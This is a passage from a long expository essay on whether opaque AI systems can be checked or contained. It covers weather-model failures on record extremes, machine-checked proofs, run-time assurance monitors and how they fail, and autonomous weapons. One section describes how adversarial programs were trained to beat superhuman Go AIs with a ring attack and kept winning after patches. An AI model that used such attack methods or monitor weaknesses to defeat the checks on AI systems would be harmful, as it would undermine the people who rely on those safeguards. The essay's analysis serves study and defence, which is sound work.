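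On ordinary global weather, the copies did about equally well. On the Category 5 storms, the copies trained on strong storms did fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The copies trained without strong storms rarely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, although the actual pressures fell below 970. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Someone relying on them would have expected a moderate storm, and nothing in the forecast would have indicated that the storm was outside the range of the training data.

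Other copies were trained without the strong storms of just one ocean region, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They predicted Category 5 storms there much better than the copies trained without any strong storms. So a model can apply what it learned in one region to another if the events work in the same way. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall to its having learned from similar events in other regions. The successful forecasts of Melissa also fit this pattern. Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, but stronger storms had occurred elsewhere, such as Hurricane Patricia off Mexico in 2015.

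A storm with a rare path can be hard for an AI model to forecast even when its strength is familiar. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### The dispute about records

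Researchers debated for much of 2026 whether this weakness is general. In April, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single physics-based forecast. It identified every case in 2020 in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring places counted separately. The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors on these records grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as though they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in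 their training data.

Two papers in October argued that the comparison was unfair because these learned models forecast averages. Suppose each of 100 days has a 90% chance of reaching 36 degrees and a 10% chance of reaching 42, and the local record is 40. The average is 36.6. On the ten or so days that reach 42, this forecast is 5.4 degrees too low, although no better forecast of the average exists. Zhang and colleagues had also compared the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and HRES was still more accurate. But that comparison has the same problem, because an average seldom breaks a record. An ensemble can show the 10% chance of breaking the record.

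Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records set in 2022 were hotter than every run of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For WeatherNext 2, the share was between 9% and 17%. The result depends partly on which reconstruction of the year's weather is used to judge the forecasts. One standard reconstruction contains about 623,000 record-breaking cases and another about 796,000, but only about 317,000 cases appear in both. The learned models did clearly better against the second, but their results against the first were mixed. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. About half of the stations' records were hotter than every run of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% or 63% for the physics-based one. Some of those misses must come from comparing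 a thermometer in one spot with a forecast for a whole grid square.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on 2022 and measured how far each new extreme lay beyond the old record, in units of the usual year-to-year variation. In two-day forecasts of heat two units beyond the record, the learned ensembles scored 55% to 62% better than the physics-based one. Most of this gain came from avoiding false alarms, since by the paper's measure the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. When such heat did occur, the overall forecasts of WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, were 18% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. For wind, one of the learned ensembles did worse than the physics-based one even at the old record.

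There were only 28 such cases of extreme heat, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Together, the October papers are good evidence against a general rule that learned models cannot forecast beyond the local record. They don't refute Sun and colleagues, because a temperature that would set a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data has many examples of such temperatures. Newer models have also made tropical cyclones a better test than they were in early 2025. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 cyclones, found that two operational learned models had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than across the globe. But a category of storm that occurs only a few times a year provides few trials, however good the models become.

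### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how many trials are enough. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

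p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure allow one to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Claiming that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

The time needed to collect 30,000 trials varies enormously between fields. The frequencies in this table are rough, and the last column assumes that every trial is independent and none fails.

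| What the system forecasts | Trials | Time to collect 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rain in 100 distant towns | 36,500 a year | 10 months |
| Tomorrow's rain in one town | 365 a year | 82 years |
| Tropical cyclones worldwide | about 85 a year | 350 years |
| Category 5 storms, at the rate in Sun and colleagues' test | about 3 a year | 9,000 years |
| Wars between states | about one every 2 years | 60,000 years |
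| Pandemics of respiratory disease | about one every 20 years | 600,000 years |

Nobody would demand a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from a forecast of war. But even showing that a system misses fewer than one pandemic in ten would take about 30 trials without a failure, or some 600 years. If a system had correctly predicted the course of all six or so pandemics since 1900, its failure rate could still be up to 39% by the exact formula.

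Proving reliability is harder than the table suggests, because the trials in these fields are neither independent nor alike. The banking crises that hit dozens of countries in 2008 largely spread from one country to another, so a system that predicted all of them would have passed something closer to one trial than to dozens. We can learn little about a war fought with drones from a war in 1870. Developers often try to make up for the shortage of trials by testing a system on past events, but the test proves very little if the system learned from records of those events or if they kept adjusting it until it got them right.

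Running many trials doesn't solve the problem of rare events either, because 30,000 good forecasts of ordinary days only support a claim about ordinary days. A kind of storm that comes once in 30,000 days will probably appear in a record of that length once or not at all. The system could fail on every such storm and still have an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The FourCastNet copies trained without strong storms had this kind of flaw.

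Researchers can create some extra trials. Sun and colleagues withheld extreme events from training and then tested on them, so the events were new to the system. Others create events that haven't happened. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to its starting conditions until a weather model turned it west like Hurricane Sandy, with an even lower central pressure. Such storms are useful for planning evacuations and for training, but they are weaker as tests, because a system that forecasts them correctly has only been shown to agree with the model that made them.

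### What physical understanding adds

The equations in a physics-based model apply to air at 45 degrees just as they do at 35, even if nobody has recorded 45 degrees in that town. This gives forecasters a reason to trust the model beyond the range of its tests, much as London's engineer can trust a bridge that nobody has yet loaded to its limit. The reason isn't conclusive, because physics-based models still approximate things too small to calculate, such as individual clouds, and meteorologists tune these approximations to past weather. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble still missed two fifths of the heat records in 2022.

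Understanding also helps people decide which past trials are relevant to a new case. The training data for the FourCastNet copies left out strong tropical storms but included many storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low. A meteorologist would have known that these were not enough, because tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. A statistician looking only at pressure might have missed this. The meteorologist would also have had reason to hope that training on Pacific typhoons could help a model predict Atlantic hurricanes, since both work in the same way.

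Checking whether a model's output obeys physical laws does not always separate reliable models from unreliable ones. In a real tropical cyclone, the forces on the circling air nearly balance. Sun and colleagues found that this balance broke down within about 200 km of the centre in FourCastNet's forecasts, whether or not the model had been trained on strong storms. The check would have flagged both versions, although only one failed badly on Category 5 storms. A failed check may be a better reason to investigate a model than to reject it.

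A physics-based model can also provide a check on learned models. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models tended to err on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. Agreement among three of them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a physics-based model is more likely to disagree when all three are wrong. The Hurricane Center still blends both kinds. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, and that specialists have to judge which ones suit a given storm. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), where Zhang works, suggests combining the two approaches in one model and adding simulated extremes to the training data.

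Epidemiologists have some theory to rely on. If each patient infects two others, they can work out how fast cases will grow, even for a new virus, though they have to measure that number of infections, and it changes once people start staying at home. Nobody has comparable equations for wars or banking crises, so a black box that forecasts them has no such theory to support it, and it has had too few trials to show that it is reliable.

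Forecasters had good reason to follow DeepMind's model on Isaias when the physics-based models disagreed with it, because it had a strong record on storms of that size. That record would be much weaker evidence of the model's reliability for a storm stronger than any yet recorded. If the physics-based models predicted a far more violent landfall for such a storm than DeepMind's model did, forecasters would be wise to warn people about it.

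## Whether a solution nobody understands can be checked or contained

A forecaster has to wait for the storm to find out whether she was right, but people can check answers to many other problems immediately, with far less work than finding them. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. Confirming the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97.

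This check works however she found the numbers. She might have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or copied the answer from a machine that nobody understands. Finding the factors also gets harder relative to checking them as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets today's computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

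Yampolskiy argues that nobody can foresee every decision of a smarter system. His argument matters less where people can easily check an answer, because they can reject a wrong one before acting on it. But an easy check may not cover everything they want to know. A railway planner can quickly confirm that a timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, but confirming that no better timetable exists could take her longer than drawing it up did.

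### Proofs that a computer has checked

The strictest checks are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people state a theorem in exact symbols and then give a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The check doesn't depend on why anyone chose a step, so a mathematician who trusts the kernel can accept a theorem even if she can't follow the proof.

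A person who relies on a proof checker such as Lean still has to read what the theorem says. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero. If somebody forgot to exclude it, a machine could "refute" the theorem in one line, 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. The mistake would be in the statement, and only a person who knew what Fermat meant could catch it. Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof because the statement is much shorter, although in modern research the definitions behind it can be long.

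OpenAI has published results both with and without formal proofs that a machine can recheck. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page document from August 2026 in which every result came with such a proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, although an internal model produced the arguments.

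In a later and much larger release on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

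OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing 722 of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

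The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. In late November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised are only about 2% of the total, but that reflects only the errors people found quickly, and there may be many more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

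Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. These failures don't matter for a theorem that Lean has checked, just as a hundred wrong guesses at 83 × 97 wouldn't make the right answer any less correct. They do matter for the other manuscripts, because if the model often wrote convincing proofs of false statements, readers should be more suspicious of a convincing proof that nobody has checked.

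Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. If that paper's result has a Lean proof, he can use the result while he tries to understand the argument. Without one, he has to work through an argument he can't follow or set it aside. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

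A Lean proof may not match the written proof that people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model found the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the one in the paper.

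A check also doesn't help people who can't carry it out. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. But OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases it, other mathematicians have only OpenAI's word that the proof is correct.

### Designs that engineers can measure

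Engineers can't prove in Lean that a manufactured chip will work, but they can build it and measure it. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton University, and his colleagues described a method for designing radio-frequency chips with a neural network. Phones and radar use these chips to send and receive high-frequency signals, and patterns of metal on the chip guide and combine those signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton method instead divides the area into small squares and can put metal in any of them. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many for anyone to examine.

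Calculating a single pattern's behaviour from the laws of electromagnetism is slow, so the researchers trained a network on simulated patterns until it could predict their behaviour almost instantly. A search program then used the network's predictions to look for a pattern that met the specification, which took minutes. The resulting layouts look random, and Sengupta said people can't really understand them, although they can outperform conventional designs. He also said the method makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

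The designers can find these mistakes without understanding the layout or trusting the network. They need to run the slow calculation only once, on the pattern the search has chosen, and can then manufacture the chip and measure it, as the Princeton group did with a broadband amplifier. The calculation relies on well-understood physics, so only the search is opaque. A measurement covers only the frequencies and temperatures that the engineers test, but the engineers know in advance which ones the chip has to handle, and its layout won't change after it is made. A hospital doesn't know in advance which patients it will have to treat, and its patients change over time.

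### Controlling a fusion plasma

Engineers can't test every decision of a machine controller in this way, because it responds to events as they happen. The plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research, is one of the hardest things to control. Plasma is gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and magnetic fields keep it away from the walls. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, it accelerates unless the magnets push it back.

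If the drift doubles every millisecond, it will be about a million times larger after 20 milliseconds, so nobody could rely on magnet settings chosen in advance. But if a controller measures the plasma 10,000 times a second, the drift grows by only about 7% between measurements. People can therefore control some systems whose distant future they could never predict, because the controller keeps getting new measurements, while a weather forecast for next week has to rely on today's.

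In 2022, Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, reported an experiment of this kind in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They used TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. The researchers replaced these with one neural network that read the sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for matching a target shape and current. The researchers also trained it to avoid conditions that they knew the simulator represented badly.

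They then ran the network on the real tokamak without further training. In one test, it kept the edge of the plasma within about a centimetre of the target on average. It also produced several other shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. These results are better evidence than any number of successful simulations, because the real plasma was not subject to the simulator's errors.

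In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo and colleagues tried to prevent tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a way that lets heat escape. This can end the experiment abruptly. The researchers used records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to train a network that predicts the risk of tearing. They then trained a controller to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape, keeping the pressure high and the predicted risk below a limit. In the experiment, the plasma stayed stable, whereas a tear developed in a comparison run with conventional control.

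The predicted risk stayed below the limit, but this isn't very informative because the predictions came from the network the researchers were testing. The instruments provided an independent check and detected no tear, but the published comparison involved only a few runs. Even ten runs without a tear would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four, by the formula in the previous section.

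Researchers can accept failures like this in a small tokamak because losing the plasma wastes little more than a few seconds of experiment. In a much larger machine, such as the ITER reactor under construction in France, suddenly losing the plasma could cause serious damage. ITER's operators will need some other reason for confidence before they let a neural network control the magnets.

### A backup that takes over

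They might get it by limiting what the network can do. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks an opaque controller's behaviour and switches to a simple backup before the machine leaves a region known to be safe. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, described an influential version. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, so the main controller can be as complicated as they like. The drug pump described earlier, whose software never orders more than 10 millilitres, works on a similar principle, but it needs to check only one number, whereas a monitor often has to calculate what could happen next.

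For example, a driverless truck might be heading towards a wall in a depot. A neural network normally controls its speed, and a backup system can only brake. A monitor repeatedly calculates whether the backup could still stop the truck before the wall if the network did the worst thing possible until the brakes took hold.

Let d be the distance to the wall, v the truck's speed, A its greatest possible acceleration and b the deceleration that the brakes provide. Let T be the time until the next check plus the delay before the brakes work. If the network accelerates as hard as it can for the whole of T, the truck will travel vT + ½AT² and reach a speed of v + AT. It will then need (v + AT)²/2b to stop. The monitor therefore switches to the backup when

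d ≤ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b

At 10 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and T = 0.5, the three terms are 5, 0.25 and 12.1 metres, which add up to 17.35 metres. The network can take any action while the truck is farther than that from the wall. The backup controller takes over and brakes at the first check where the truck is closer. It should keep control until the truck is well outside the limit, since otherwise control could keep switching between the two.

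This guarantee requires knowing how fast the truck can accelerate, but not what the network will do. The monitor also has to forecast only half a second ahead, so this approach can suit some chaotic systems. If errors double every 0.2 seconds, an error in the first measurement grows about sixfold in half a second. In five seconds it grows by a factor of more than 30 million, so a backup that needed five seconds to work would be useless.

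But the guarantee depends on the numbers being right. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes are half as good as the engineers assumed. The truck needs about 29 metres to stop, but the monitor still waits until the wall is about 17 metres away. In the worst case, the truck hits the wall at nearly 8 metres per second, even though the monitor and the backup both did what their designers had proved they would. The engineers could assume that the floor is always wet, but then the backup would often brake when it didn't need to, and the depot would lose some of the benefit of using a network.

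The monitor also needs the distance to the wall. If that distance comes from a neural network that interprets camera images, the guarantee still depends on an opaque system. A laser that measures the distance directly would be easier to verify, although it might not detect a glass door.

The backup also needs something safe to do. A truck can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so the backup on American F-16 fighters rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. Here the pilot, who may be unconscious, is the equivalent of the opaque controller. The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots.

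Many important decisions don't have a safe fallback. If a patient may have sepsis, giving her a drug and withholding it can both be dangerous. Doctors can set a maximum dose, but they can't identify blood test results that guarantee a simple backup could still save her. A monitor also protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. For example, a delivery truck whose monitor keeps it from hitting walls could still take every parcel to the wrong address.

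### Moves that nobody could check

Chess and Go have exact rules, but people usually can't prove that a move is good because there are too many possible continuations. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where professionals rarely played at that stage. One of its networks, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. The commentators couldn't tell at first whether it was a mistake.

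AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move, but one win is weak evidence that any single move out of more than two hundred was good. In the fourth game, AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's unexpected 78th move and lost. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, but that its own estimate of the game did not reflect this until about move 87. An observer therefore could not have relied on that estimate to judge whether a baffling move was good or bad.

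The best reason to trust such a program is its record, and by 2022 the strongest Go programs had a far better record than any person. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained a second program by rewarding it for wins against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could feed positions to KataGo's network and see the outputs, but it couldn't see the network's internal workings.

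A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a simple safeguard that stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost the next 1,000 games.

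This was a form of containment, and it worked completely against the danger the researchers knew about. But when they trained the attacker again, it learned a different trick. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which was enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs could beat the attacker. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

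People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. More ordinary games probably wouldn't have exposed them, since ordinary opponents don't try to build rings. An opponent can deliberately make the next game unlike those in the program's record.

### Trying to repair the Go programs

Developers can train a program on its failures. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions where a ring attack was under way. Soon the original attack almost never worked. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program.

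In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence after more training, along with two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was responsible for the weakness. They then trained new attackers against all three defences.

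| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The attack that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computing power. But training the attack that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat, so the attackers had a large advantage.

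Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. In the 91% attack, by contrast, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. People can easily learn to defend against rings, and the differences between the variations hardly matter to them. The programs apparently learned to recognise the particular rings they had trained on without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never have to understand rings.

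People needed an opaque attacker to find the weakness in an opaque program, but once they had seen the weakness, they could understand it well enough to exploit it. Wang and colleagues also found a few places inside KataGo's network that responded differently when a ring was complete. They knew to look for these only because they had already learned from the attack what the problem was.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

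People can also understand a program's strengths afterwards. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have.

They compared the continuations AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered, and searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the two, treating each pattern as a possible chess concept. They discarded any that a second AI system couldn't learn from examples, and any that contained nothing new compared with human games. They then used the remaining patterns to find chess positions that illustrated each concept.

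Four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

These percentages come from only 12 or 16 positions per player at each stage, so the last player's improvement amounts to one extra position. Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's help, and the second set of positions may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and some players mentioned its move in their notes but then decided against it.

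The players' written comments are perhaps better evidence that they understood something. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn would drive it away, then retreated it to the natural square. The grandmaster had moved it there immediately. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defences around the enemy king. In one continuation, AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained correctly what the pawn move had changed. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four positions to two.

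Another concept, which involved playing for space instead of winning back lost material, was harder to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson but missed it in a different position afterwards. Schut and colleagues think some concepts may need more examples than they provided. Their method also finds only concepts that the network represents fairly simply, so it may miss others.

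The grandmasters learned why certain moves work in chess, but not how AlphaZero's network found them. They also learned this late, since AlphaZero had been playing at a superhuman level since 2017. Mathematicians can wait that long to understand a proof that Lean has checked, because they can use the theorem in the meantime. The commentators watching move 37 had no such check, and an explanation six years later would not have helped anyone who had to decide that afternoon whether to trust the move.

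## Whether opponents make unpredictability necessary: weapons and markets

KataGo kept losing to the ring attack because its opponent could rely on it to repeat its mistake. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, can show when it helps to be unpredictable, and to whom.

### A guard and two sites

A guard can protect one of two sites each night. An attacker gains 3 if he enters the first site while it is unguarded, 1 if he enters the second, and nothing if he meets the guard. If the guard always stays at the first site, the attacker goes to the second and gains 1. If the guard always stays at the second, the attacker gains 3. A rota of three nights at the first site and one at the second is worse than always guarding the first, because once the attacker has worked out the rota, he gains 1 on three nights and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5.

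Suppose instead that the guard chooses at random each night, going to the first site with probability p. The attacker's expected gain is 3(1 − p) if he attacks the first site and p if he attacks the second. He will attack the site with the larger expected gain.

| Probability of guarding the first site | Expected gain at the first site | Expected gain at the second site | The attacker's best result |
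|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As p rises, the first gain falls and the second grows, so the guard does best where they are equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4. The attacker can then expect only 0.75 wherever he attacks, while any fixed choice by the guard would let the attacker gain at least 1.

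To follow this rule, the guard can draw a card from a shuffled pack every evening and go to the second site if it is a spade. His employer can understand the rule completely and check the calculation behind it. She could even publish the rule, because an attacker who knows that the guard goes to the first site with probability 3/4 still can't expect more than 0.75. Only that evening's card has to stay secret, and only until the attacker has chosen a site. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this kind of reasoning to schedule its police checkpoints and dog patrols.

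So opponents can make unpredictability necessary, but that doesn't justify a system its own side can't understand. Such a system may not surprise the enemy, as KataGo's defeats showed. An enemy who captured an opaque weapon and tested it for long enough might predict its mistakes better than the army that built it could.

Explanations can still help an opponent when the rule is fixed. If a bank announces that it examines every transfer above $10,000, fraudsters will send $9,900. The bank therefore has a reason to keep the threshold from fraudsters, and perhaps from customers, but not from its own staff or its regulator.

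### Strategies too large to read

Few real contests are as simple as the guard's. In a more complex game such as poker, a program's best strategy may assign a probability to each option in trillions of situations, too many for the program's owner to read.

Parts of poker are easy to explain. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100 on the last round, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff with one that is sure to lose. Her opponent can pay $100 to see her cards. He wins $200 if she is bluffing and loses $100 if she isn't. If a share b of her bets are bluffs, he breaks even on average by paying when 200b = 100(1 − b), which gives b = 1/3. He does better by always folding if she bluffs less often than that, and by always paying if she bluffs more often.

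A whole game contains far too many such situations for anyone to examine. In 2015, Michael Bowling and his colleagues at the University of Alberta described Cepheus, a program that plays a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even after they merged equivalent situations, the game had about 14 trillion points at which a player must choose an action.

But people know a great deal about Cepheus without reading its strategy. It learned by playing against itself and keeping a running total, for each option, of how much better it would have done by choosing that option. It chose options with higher totals more often. The researchers also calculated that a perfect opponent could win, on average, less than a thousandth of the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand from the finished strategy. Like the guard's 0.75, this limit holds for every possible opponent,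 including one who knows the whole strategy.

Nobody can calculate this figure exactly for the much larger game in which players choose the size of their bets. Trust in Libratus, a program that beat four leading professionals at the two-player version in 2017, therefore had to rest largely on its record. The mathematical guarantee holds only for two players whose gains and losses cancel out, so even a perfect calculation would not provide it for games with three or more players.

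The reply is therefore right that some good strategies are too long to explain in full. But they are long because many different situations can arise, not because they have to surprise an opponent. Plans that involve no opponent, such as railway timetables, can be just as long.

### What a commander has to foresee

A commander has good reason to vary the route and timing of her patrols, but she also needs to know what her weapons will hit. She can do both if she chooses at random among attacks whose effects she has already foreseen, since the enemy can't tell which one is coming.

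The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, because people using them often can't foresee the effects. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". In August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that are unpredictable. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), unpredictable weapons are those whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, so this part of the ban would require predictable outcomes rather than explanations.

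The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also illustrates why good software isn't enough. If an army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, the bus becomes a lawful target, but it stops being one when it returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon sent to find that bus might identify it correctly and still kill civilians. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This limit would make the outcome easier to predict without requiring anybody to explain how the weapon recognises a tank.

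The ICRC and the US Department of Defense also ask for explainability. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) notes this demand and then criticises it. The Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, since a good track record is hardest to rely on when adversaries do so.

### Wood's handlers

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks explanations help the engineers who design and repair a weapon much more than the soldiers who use it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, heads for anything that transmits like a radar station. A soldier needs to know when such a missile works and when it doesn't, but she doesn't have to be able to repair it.

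Holland Michel's report for UNIDIR describes a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Nobody can know exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into them, and that people should ask whether they can predict what the drone will do *given* what it meets.

Explanations don't help much with this during a mission. If a weapon acts without supervision, nobody is there to read them. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every target from every angle and in all weathers, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a person does supervise the weapon, she may have only seconds to decide. Wood also worries that explanations will make soldiers overconfident. An army might assume that anyone who can read a system's explanations can operate it, and so spend less on training people with that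 system.

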